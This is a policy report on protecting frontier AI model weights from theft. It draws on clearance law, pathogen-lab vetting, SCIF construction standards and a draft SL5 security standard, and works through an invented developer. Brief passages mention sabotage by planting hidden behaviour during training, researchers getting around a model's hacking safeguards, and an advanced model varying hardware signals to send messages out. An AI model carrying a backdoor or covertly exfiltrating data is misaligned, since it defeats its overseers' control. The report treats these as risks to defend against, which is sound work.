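2. The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it.
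3. A developer that trains a model with its own money, staff and computers normally produces weights that meet none of these conditions.

It follows that the weights of an ordinary commercial model are not classified, and a clearance imposes no duty to protect them.

Part 117 explicitly ties a facility clearance to classified information. The company must need access to that information for a "legitimate" government requirement, and DCSA may end the clearance when the need ends. A developer with an extremely dangerous model but no government work would have no way to get a clearance.

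The main obstacle to classifying frontier weights is ownership. Section 1.1 of Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. The weights might meet the order's other conditions, since officials may classify scientific and technological matters that relate to national security if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do.

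The government probably could not get past this obstacle by regulating the weights and calling that "control". The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated a private company's model. The program's 2006 manual was more explicit. Officials could classify information that a contractor developed on its own only if it incorporated classified information that the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

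Private weights are normally unclassified, but there are exceptions. If a developer trains a version of its model on secret documents, the new weights may contain some of their contents, and the company would have to treat that version as classified. Weights that a company trains for an agency under contract are information produced for the government, so they can be classified too. Officials can also classify what they learn about a private model, such as the results of their own tests of how well it helps to design weapons. In each case, the original commercial weights stay unclassified, although a thief would want them just as much.

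### Ways around the obstacle

The government could write the protection into its contracts. An agency could pay for a training run that produced weights for it, or buy a proprietary interest in an existing model. Either would make it possible to classify the weights, but the developer could then run the model only on accredited systems and show it only to cleared people. Few companies would sell their flagship model on those terms. A less restrictive clause could leave the weights unclassified and require the developer to guard every copy to a set level as a condition of the sale. But a company can refuse any contract. Mitch and colleagues point out that firms that don't depend on government work can opt out of the whole clearance program if they find the rules too burdensome. The developers most able to refuse are the ones with the largest commercial income, which probably include those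 with the most valuable weights.

A new statute would also bind companies that would not volunteer. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 already extends one part of the clearance system, the FOCI check, to many Pentagon contractors with contracts above $5 million, whether or not they handle classified information. It generally exempts commercial products and services, which might include a subscription to an AI model. MITRE found that contractors were still waiting for clear guidance on how the $5 million threshold works.

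Nuclear power has a closer precedent. Reactor owners write their own security plans, and a statute makes them protect the details as "safeguards information", a category that is unclassified but closed to the public. Congress could create a similar category for model weights, with its own rules on storage, access and foreign investors, without classifying them. So far it has opted for advice that companies are free to ignore. ClearanceJobs describes a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act that directs the government to write an AI security playbook covering model weights, insider threats and personnel vetting.

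Critics can fairly ask how a statute requiring developers to secure their weights would treat a developer that wants to publish them. Guarding a file against a foreign intelligence service makes little sense if the owner may post it online the next day. But a ban on publication would go much further than a duty to prevent theft, and opponents would challenge it as a restraint on speech. The statute could instead let developers decide whether to publish, and apply the security duty only while the weights stay private. That rule would be easier to defend in court, but it would also reward a company for releasing a dangerous model, because release would end the security duty.

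The Atomic Energy Act is the broadest precedent. It treats data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials as "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates them, without an official having to classify them first. This doctrine, known as "born secret", also covers private work. In 2001 the Energy Department used it to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

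In principle, Congress could declare frontier model weights born secret in the same way, but the doctrine's legal footing is less certain than the statute's age suggests. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

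The practical objection is stronger. Bomb designs have only one lawful customer, and keeping them secret does the public little harm. A frontier model makes money by serving millions of people, and under the rule its developer would have to move that service onto classified systems or shut it down. The rule would also apply immediately to staff without clearances, including the people who had just trained the model.

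The existing act might already apply to some models. If a model could supply a workable weapon design, a lawyer could argue that its weights contain restricted data. But the argument would cover only nuclear knowledge, and a developer might avoid it by training the model to remove that knowledge, leaving it just as useful for hacking.

Invention secrecy orders are the narrowest of these tools. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency believes that publication would harm national security. The order can cover a wholly private invention, it lasts for a year at a time, and the inventor may claim compensation. But the process starts with a patent application, and developers generally keep their weights as trade secrets, so the patent office would never see them. An order also mainly bans disclosure, so it would do little to prevent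 theft. It might occasionally suit a new training method that a company wanted to patent.

A statute with its own unclassified category looks like the most workable of these routes. It would cover developers that don't sell to the government and would let them keep selling to everyone else. Contract clauses could come sooner and would let officials test the requirements before Congress wrote them into law.

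### A guarded copy and an unguarded original

Even a developer that sells to the government may leave its main systems outside the government's rules. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that federal agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models through approved cloud services. This let the companies serve government customers without applying the full set of security controls to their own development systems.

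This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the customer, because the approved cloud keeps an agency's sensitive questions from outsiders. It also gives some protection to the weights, but only to the copy stored there. The developer's researchers work with another copy elsewhere, and a thief who takes that one gets the same model. The government can limit how many copies of a secret paper document exist and require the same care for each, but it has no say over copies of a commercial model outside its own enclave.

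Development systems also need protection against sabotage. Someone who plants hidden behavior in a model during training can pass it on to every later copy, including the one the government uses, and the enclave's security would not keep it out.

Mitch and colleagues propose to close part of the gap through purchasing rules. Under their SecureAI plan, a developer would need authorization before federal agencies could use its models, and would have to show that it had built them securely. Outside assessors would audit the developer periodically, and it could lose its authorization if it fell short. The plan needs no classified information and no act of Congress. As with every contract rule, strict requirements may drive developers away, and the RAND team itself rates the plan's likely level of security as medium in its comparison of governance options.

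### What would change at the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer's defense contract requires 20 of its engineers to read secret documents, and a sovereign fund owns 6 percent of its shares with no right to a board seat. The Pentagon sponsors the developer for a facility clearance, and the developer's board passes a resolution that bars the fund from classified information. The company appoints its security officers and waits for their clearances.

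A facility clearance would help in some ways. A named senior manager would answer to the government for security, and the company would have to tell DCSA who owned it and report significant changes. The company would also have to run an insider threat program. But that program is meant for people with access to classified information, so it could cover only the 20 engineers and leave out most of the 200 employees who can copy the weights. The 60 foreign nationals among them would keep their access, because the weights would still be unclassified. The reviews would not cover the two leased data centers, which would hold no classified information. If the engineers read their classified documents at a Pentagon office, the company's own office might not need a secure room.

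The recruited employee from the earlier example could therefore copy the model without accessing anything the clearance protects. DCSA might give the company a good rating the same week, and the rating would be accurate.

The company would be no better off if officials found a way to classify the weights. It would have to remove the 60 foreign nationals from the work, at least until the government made exceptions for some of them, and the other 140 employees would wait five to eight months for clearances at current processing speeds. It would also have to take its public service offline or rebuild it on accredited systems. These changes would make the weights harder to steal, but they might put the company out of business.

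A clearance could also let some of the developer's staff read secret warnings, such as a restricted annex describing how foreign services steal models. Part 117 has a separate program through which the Department of Homeland Security can admit operators of critical infrastructure so that they can receive classified threat information. If AI developers qualified, the invented company could clear its security chief and a few defenders without first winning a classified contract. They could then turn the warnings into instructions that their uncleared colleagues, including the foreign nationals, were allowed to follow.

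## Vetting the people with access: the rules for dangerous pathogens

A facility clearance imposes duties only for classified information, so it would leave most of the invented developer's 200 people unchecked. The rules for dangerous pathogens apply to anyone who holds the pathogens, whether or not anything about them is classified. A private university that keeps Ebola virus for its own research must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and nobody there may have access to the virus until the FBI has checked them. Because Ebola is a Tier 1 agent, the university must also decide for itself whether it trusts each person who will have access.

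The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. Part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules for agents that threaten people, and two similar parts cover agents that threaten animals and plants. The vetting is much more extensive than the watchlist check for chemical workers, so it is the closest American precedent for a company whose dangerous asset is unclassified.

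### From a forged letterhead to Tier 1

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory microbes. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how Harris faxed a forged letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials, then became suspicious when he phoned to complain about the wait. Police found them unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

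Congress passed a law the next year, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, but the list was probably incomplete because of this gap in the law. An AI law that required registration only when a developer released or transferred a model would have the same gap, because a company could train a dangerous model and use it only internally.

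Two laws followed. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess listed agents. Under the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002, possession alone was enough to require registration, and the government had to screen everyone with access.

The rules then applied much the same security to every agent on the list. In Executive Order 13546, signed in July 2010, President Obama acknowledged that such rules could discourage research. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the order directed officials to set the most dangerous agents apart as Tier 1, explore graded protection for them, and consider shortening the list. An October 2012 rule carried this out. Tier 1 now includes anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease.

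### What the FBI checks

Each laboratory has a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for its compliance. This official names everyone with a legitimate need for access and obtains an identification number for each. For the security risk assessment, applicants complete form FD-961 and provide fingerprints. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group receives both, searches electronic records, and reports to the program, which decides whether to approve access. Approval lasts up to three years, and the program can cancel it at any time. According to CDC guidance, someone approved at one laboratory can work at another without a second check.

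The law bars nine kinds of "restricted person" from access to dangerous pathogens. They include people who are under indictment for or have been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives from justice, illegal drug users, people who are in the country unlawfully, and people with a dishonorable discharge from the military. Certain legal findings about mental illness also disqualify a person, as does membership in a terrorist organization. The last category covers people who act for a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, and nationals of such a country who are not permanent US residents.

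The FBI also looks for people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of involvement with a violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The last category would include the employee at the invented developer whom a foreign intelligence service recruited. But the FBI would find him in a records search only if an agency already suspected him, and a competent intelligence service would prefer a recruit with a clean record.

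The nationality bar covers most Iranians and North Koreans but not Chinese or Russians, because China and Russia are not on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. A Chinese scientist can apply if she is in the United States with a valid visa.

The rules define "access" to include the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a person with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need an escort or an extra lock between them and the agent. An AI rule with the same definition would cover a system administrator who never uses the weights but could give himself permission to copy them. The invented developer might have to vet more than 200 people, some of them employed by the landlord of its data centers.

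### How many people fail

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organizations, 119 of them with Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people approved for access. During the year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Of those 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying mental health finding. Four people appealed, and none succeeded.

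This works out to about one refusal for every 234 approvals. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would lose about one of its 200 people. The check may still be useful despite the low figure, because laboratories have little reason to nominate someone who will obviously fail, and some people never apply. But none of the reasons for refusal in 2024 involved terrorism or a foreign government. The check mainly finds people whose past or legal status already appears in government records.

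Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. They recovered one of the lost items and attributed the other eight to poor recordkeeping. This record is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a scientist could take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the vial count. Someone could likewise copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

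Weights are easier to protect in two other respects. A thief needs only a few living cells of a pathogen but terabytes of weights, which are harder to move unnoticed. Morse also asks whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating an agent from nature. Frontier models don't occur in nature, so a thief has to go through someone or something with access to a copy.

### The employer's own judgment

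For Tier 1 agents, section 11(f) of the rules also requires employers to assess each person's suitability, beginning before that person gets access. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance suggests a "whole person" review of where applicants have lived, worked and studied, along with their criminal record, visa status and references. Interviewers can ask referees whether the applicant has conflicting allegiances or might be vulnerable to coercion. Reviewers weigh good information along with bad, and may give an applicant credit for volunteering an old arrest.

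Much of this is optional. The rules do not require credit checks or drug tests, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lets each laboratory decide how to document its assessments. A laboratory may use the investigation behind an employee's security clearance in its review, but it may not cover everything the laboratory needs to know. Inspectors look for a written program, check that everyone involved has enrolled and had training, and interview staff. They can confirm that a laboratory assesses its people much more easily than they can confirm that it judges them well.

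The employer must keep monitoring each person's suitability for as long as that person has access. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance reviews and periodic checks of criminal records and visas. Staff must also have a way to report troubling behavior or conditions, both their own and their colleagues'. If the employer learns that someone has become a restricted person, the Responsible Official must remove that person's access immediately and notify the program.

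Continuing review is the part most worth copying for AI, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit an engineer years after the company hires her. But it depends on colleagues' willingness to report concerns, and they may protect a friend or use a report to settle a grudge. People may also hide depression or debt, and put off getting help, if they think they will lose their job by admitting it. A developer could reduce this risk by treating a temporary loss of access as routine and keeping the person on full pay.

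### Three barriers and a login

Tier 1 laboratories also need better physical protection. Section 11 requires at least three barriers, each of which must delay an intruder trying to reach the agent. The laboratory must monitor one of them in all conditions, and only people with FBI approval may pass the last. Guards or police must reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm. If they can't, the barriers must be strong enough to hold off an intruder until help arrives.

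The Responsible Official oversees all this and must do so in person at the site, not by telephone or video. The official must ensure that every registered space is inspected each year and must have the authority to act for the whole organization. Y-12, with its two contractors, lacked such a person.

A laboratory's barriers work because a thief has to come to the pathogen. An AI engineer can often reach the weights through a login, perhaps from home or another country, where no one can escort her. A two-terabyte model would take less than three minutes to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, so guards who arrived after 15 minutes would be too late. If hardware limited outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 44 hours, which would give guards time to respond. Without such a limit, vetting staff would protect weights much less than it protects pathogens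 in a laboratory.

### The suspect who already had access

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an insider. Its chief suspect was Bruce Ivins, who had researched anthrax for two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died in 2008, apparently by suicide, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

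The letters predated both the FBI check and the suitability assessment, so the case did not test the present system. But Ivins had a security clearance, and he kept his access for years after the FBI's checks began in 2003. A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed his records and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from the clearance if the Army had known of it. In 2000 he had written to a former colleague about his paranoid thoughts.

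If the FBI was right about Ivins, a records check would probably have missed him, since he had no conviction and no court had committed him to an institution. An employer that read his medical history and encouraged colleagues to report concerns would have had a better chance of identifying him as a risk. The 2012 rule added that kind of assessment. Nobody can say how many attacks it has prevented, because such attacks were already extremely rare.

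The other well-known failure involved no bad intent. In May 2015 the Pentagon revealed that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Staff had tried to kill the spores with radiation and then tested samples for survivors, but the radiation did not always work and the tests missed some live spores. Nearly 200 laboratories had received material from suspect batches, directly or through others, but nobody fell ill.

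Vetting could not have prevented this, because the people at Dugway were authorized and believed the spores were dead. Once a laboratory declares an agent dead, the security rules no longer apply, and people without FBI approval can open the package. An AI developer makes a similar decision when it uses training to remove weapons-making knowledge from a model and then moves the model to less secure servers. A little further training may restore that knowledge. Before a developer lowers the protection on a model, someone outside the team that altered it should try to restore the dangerous abilities.

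### What the rules cost research

The best-known attempt to measure the effect on science is a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, looked at which researchers had written them together, and compared the results with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list.

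The research grew overall after 2002, judging by the number of papers per year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors. More organizations took part, and they worked together more. American scientists also wrote more anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, although joint papers on Ebola declined.

However, the papers became much more expensive. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) reported that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of American funding before 2002, and three afterward. Across the two agents, the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Elizabeth Casman, who led the team, said all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork, according to Discover's *Study*.

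The figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the rules. Federal money for biodefense surged after the anthrax letters, and much of it paid for new laboratories and equipment, or for work that would not produce papers for years. *Klebsiella* research did not receive money on that scale, so it is an imperfect control. Some biodefense work is also not published for security reasons. The study is good evidence that research continued under the rules, but weaker evidence of what the rules cost.

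Counting papers also misses projects that nobody started. Morse cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder work on vaccines and treatments and leave society more vulnerable. Berger's study of such losses, *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018), includes abandoned research, lost training and the loss of an institution's ability to do the work at all. At the end of 2012, according to Morse, there were more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 people. By the end of 2024, both figures had fallen by about a third or more. With fewer laboratories, there are fewer places to guard, but there may also be fewer people who know how to treat the diseases. The list and the funding changed over the same period, so the rules are only one possible cause of the decline.

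Vetting would probably burden an AI developer by delaying the work of new staff. If a new engineer had to wait months for permission to work with the weights, the company might lose her to a competitor abroad. A regulator could limit this problem by allowing supervised work in the meantime, as the pathogen rules do when they let unapproved staff observe under escort.

### How a security clearance differs

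A personnel clearance involves a much deeper inquiry than the FBI's pathogen check, but fewer people can get one.

| | Pathogen check by the FBI | Tier 1 assessment by the employer | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A registered laboratory | The same laboratory | An agency or cleared company, for someone who needs classified information |
| Evidence | A form, fingerprints and government records | References, work history and interviews, largely as the employer chooses | A long questionnaire and a federal investigation, which includes interviews for top secret |
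| Afterward | Renewal every three years | Continuing review and reports from colleagues | Continuous vetting by the government and a duty to report changes |
| Foreign nationals | Eligible, apart from most nationals of state sponsors of terrorism | Eligible | Generally ineligible, apart from rare permits for limited access |

The clearance process examines debt, foreign relatives and financial interests abroad, which are more useful than a criminal record for finding someone whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. But the process is slow, whereas the FBI's pathogen check requires no interviews and should take much less time.

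Even deep vetting misses spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold them on and off for more than twenty. Both held top secret clearances throughout. Requiring a clearance reduces the odds of hiring the wrong person, but an organization that treats it as proof of loyalty may stop monitoring the people who hold one.

For an AI developer, how the rules treat foreign nationals matters more than how deep the background check goes. A noncitizen can get limited access to classified information only if they have a rare skill that the work urgently needs and no cleared American is readily available. That condition makes sense for a workforce that is almost entirely American, but few frontier AI companies have one.

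### The letter of June 12, 2026

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many have become citizens, so the share who are foreign nationals is lower, but the estimate gives some idea of how much talent a ban could exclude.

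In June 2026 the government briefly imposed something close to one. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or give any foreign person access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

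The restriction on employees is based on the American "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Defense and semiconductor companies have worked under this rule for decades. It generally exempts permanent residents, so it might not apply to some of the invented developer's 60 foreign nationals.

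Applying the idea to the use of a model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought the department lacked that power. A Harvard Law Review essay raises similar doubts about whether access to a model counts as a "release" of technology. These doubts are weaker for model weights, because an engineer who can download the file receives the technology itself.

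In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in the Miami Herald. Officials had heard that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's staff lost access along with everyone else, although neither argument was about their conduct.

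On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agency had reviewed the original letter.

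The pathogen rules are far better designed for foreign staff than this. They set out published grounds for refusal, apply them to one person at a time, and allow appeals. They also let a laboratory find out whether its people are eligible for access before it depends on them. By contrast, on a Friday evening the invented developer could lose up to 60 of the 200 people who run its models, and these might include the engineers who would respond if someone tried to steal the weights that weekend.

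### Matching the vetting to the access

Just Security proposes that developers vet employees according to what they can access. For most staff, developers would check only immigration status and government lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help make weapons, would also answer questions about travel, business and contacts in countries of concern. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

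At the invented developer, "the few" would be 200 people, because all of them can access the weights. The company could vet all 200 at the highest level, or it could reduce the number who need it. If it rebuilt its tools so that 170 of the 200 could run experiments on the model without being able to copy the weights, only 30 would need the highest level of vetting, close to the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. If foreign nationals made up the same share as before, they would be nine of the 30. The company could investigate nine people carefully, but it would be tempted to take shortcuts if it had to investigate all 60 of its foreign nationals with access.

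The questions about foreign contacts need care because a Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as does almost every other Chinese engineer. If such calls counted heavily against her, the review would in effect bar people by nationality. They should matter if someone has threatened her relatives, or if she conceals a tie she was asked to disclose. Export rules would still treat her differently from some of her colleagues. If the government placed the weights under export controls, the company would need a separate license for each Chinese employee and, according to Just Security, would have to keep each one away from the controlled work while the application was pending.

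California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. If an employee recruited by a foreign power read his own report, his handlers would learn what the company knew.

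The law also protects innocent people from mistakes, such as a report that confuses two people with the same name. The Federal Select Agent Program reminds laboratories that the pathogen rules don't override this law or any other employment law. But under those rules the FBI searches the government records, so the employer learns whether a person may have access without holding the sensitive evidence. Just Security suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would keep the intelligence and send the company a recommendation, under a presidential memorandum that offers help with vetting. It also suggests that Congress override the state's procedural rules for a small set of sensitive jobs. A person who lost access this way should be able to appeal to an official who can see the evidence.

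AI developers are tightening personnel security before any law requires it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes how Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and warned that states might put pressure on employees after they joined. OpenAI had tightened its vetting by 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

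A company can check an applicant's references but can't search the FBI's fingerprint files at will, which limits its ability to detect a false identity. The government's check for pathogens would make such a fraud harder because it links each applicant to a set of prints and requires foreign nationals to be in the country. The second requirement would exclude an impostor who appears only on video calls from abroad. The FBI performs these checks because the 2002 law requires them, so Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI developers.

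Each layer has a different chance of catching the recruited employee. He would probably pass the records check. A deeper investigation might find debts or an unexplained trip, if he had them when he applied. After that, the company would depend on a colleague noticing a change in him and reporting it, perhaps years later. The company should therefore require a second person to approve any copy of the weights, much as weapons sites forbid anyone to be alone with bomb material. The foreign service would then have to recruit two of the 30, or recruit one and trick another into approving the copy.

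## Building the rooms: standards for facilities that hold intelligence secrets

Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights does little good if a thief can reach the file without their approval. The thief might break into the building at night, plant a listening device, or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off. To guard against these methods, the US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in specially accredited rooms and buildings called SCIFs.

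A SCIF usually looks like an ordinary workplace. The only noticeable differences Fisher (2026) mentions in *Modernizing the Secure Area* are the strange locks, the heavy doors and the absence of personal electronic devices. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules. Its Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, requires every SCIF to meet the same physical and technical standards, so one agency can use a room that another has approved.

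### The officials and the construction plan

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) contains the working details. An accrediting official approves the design, oversees security during construction and accredits the finished room. A site security manager inspects the work and must report any violation to that official within three business days. A specialist reviews the plans for TEMPEST, the government's term for both the signals that leak from electronic equipment and the defenses against them.

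Security starts before the builders arrive, because a spy on the construction crew could hide a microphone in a wall. The site security manager must write a construction security plan, and the accrediting official must approve it, before anyone awards the building contract. The plan can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. For work inside the United States, the specifications recommend American companies and citizens but also allow permanent residents. The official can accept other foreign nationals if the plan includes extra precautions.

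The accrediting official may accept an unusual wall or procedure if it protects the room at least as well as the standard one, but may not accept untested substitutes for some parts, such as the combination lock. A room that exceeds the standard also needs a waiver, probably because agencies that share rooms don't want to have to meet each other's extra demands. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense communications, complains that a system meant for managing risk has become "one of pure compliance" and is much more expensive as a result.

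### Walls, alarms and leaking signals

The type of wall required depends mainly on where secrets are kept when the room is empty. In closed storage, staff lock them in approved safes, while in open storage the secrets can stay out on desks or shelves.

The standard wall has three layers of wallboard on studs, with sound-absorbing material between the studs, and runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. It meets Sound Group 3, which means a person outside might faintly hear loud speech but could not understand it. An open storage room without other layers of security around it needs a stronger wall, with steel mesh or plywood inside. Closed storage areas where nobody discusses secrets do not have to meet the sound requirement.

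Every opening in a SCIF is a potential weakness, so windows can't open and only one main entrance is allowed. Any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the area of a sheet of letter paper, generally needs steel bars or a grille, and a hatch so an inspector can check them.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the room uses closed storage. For open storage the limit is five minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth". This means the site has outer layers of protection, such as a fenced compound or a controlled building, that make it likely someone will detect an intruder before he reaches the room.

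These limits, like the 15-minute rule for pathogen laboratories, are too long to stop a thief from copying model weights over a fast connection, but the alarm would still help against a thief who had to carry out a server.

The rules on leaking signals depend on the site. The TEMPEST specialist can order radio shielding for a room with electronic equipment if the equipment's signals would otherwise be too strong at the edge of the area the occupant controls. Metal pipes may need a non-conducting section so that they don't carry signals outside. Some agencies go further. The Navy has required shielding in all its new and renovated SCIFs since July 2023, according to the SCIF builder Adamo Security.

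Phones and other portable devices are a separate problem because a phone contains a microphone, a camera and a radio. The specifications grade portable devices by risk and list prohibited uses, approved uses and precautions. In practice, people generally leave their phones outside.

### One room from design to accreditation

Suppose the invented developer's defense contract grows to include intelligence secrets, and the 20 engineers on it need a room of 2,000 square feet in the company's office. The developer already has a facility clearance. It would then go through these steps:

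1. The company and its government customer agree on the need for a room, and the accrediting official reviews the concept.
2. The TEMPEST specialist recommends any shielding, which the architect includes in the design.
3. The site security manager writes the construction security plan, and the accrediting official approves it along with the final design.
4. The company hires a builder, and the site security manager inspects the work until it is finished.
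5. The company documents the finished walls, doors, locks and alarms on a standard checklist.
6. The accrediting official confirms that the room meets the standard, accredits it and enters it in a central register.

SCIFs cost an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, so this one would cost $700,000 to $2 million. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, from a property company that advises contractors, puts planning, construction and accreditation at 12 to 24 months or longer. An industry member told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation alone was taking 12 to 18 months. These estimates are hard to reconcile, perhaps because they use different starting points, but the developer should allow about two years.

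It could also avoid building anything. Congress has set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top secret work on a service provider's systems.

An accreditation may expire, and since March 2022 it has had to include any expiry date that applies, according to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. The standards also change after a room opens. In January 2025, as Fisher describes, the Director of National Intelligence said that all SCIFs in the country must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Companies then spent much of that year deciding which older rooms were worth upgrading.

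On May 4, 2026, the counterintelligence center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield report that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies, but that a revision is coming and existing rooms may have to meet it. Contractors no longer have a common deadline, and they still have no assurance that their present rooms will remain acceptable. They also worry about what the revision will require. The industry member at the NISPPAC meeting warned that a draft government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every situation "high risk", which could force companies into expensive rebuilding.

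### Adapting the directive to model weights

A developer can't ask the government to accredit a SCIF for its commercial weights, because SCIF accreditation covers only intelligence secrets, but it can copy the standard and find someone else to approve the result. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose participants include security staff from AI developers, data center operators and government specialists.

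The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. It makes three substitutions in ICD 705:

| ICD 705 | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|
| Classified intelligence | "SL5-protected information", meaning models above a danger threshold that the company sets, and related secrets |
| A government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
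| A government security clearance | The highest of five levels in a private vetting system |

The second substitution is the weakest. Y-12's high ratings rested on its contractors' own assessments, and a chief security officer who refuses to accredit a data center may be delaying a product that the rest of the company wants to sell. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. As a precedent, cleared contractors have been able since January 2026 to approve their own open storage areas for ordinary classified material by following government procedures, but they still answer to an outside agency. An AI rule could let the company's security chief prepare the accreditation file but leave the decision to an independent assessor or the regulator.

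The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which hold the protected systems and meet SCIF construction standards, and Black Zones, which have no network path to them. A Red Zone is stricter than a SCIF in some respects. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors that admit a few people at a time. SCIF rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for unencrypted traffic leaving the room, but the draft also requires them for encrypted traffic from the most sensitive systems.

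Those systems sit in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains the model weights and the machines that need direct access to them. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs the model inside it. The enclave accepts only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Its server racks need metal enclosures that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, partly because an advanced model might vary the signals from its hardware to send messages out.

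Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave over the network, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted drives. These rules could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and the draft includes a request for ideas on how such training could be done.

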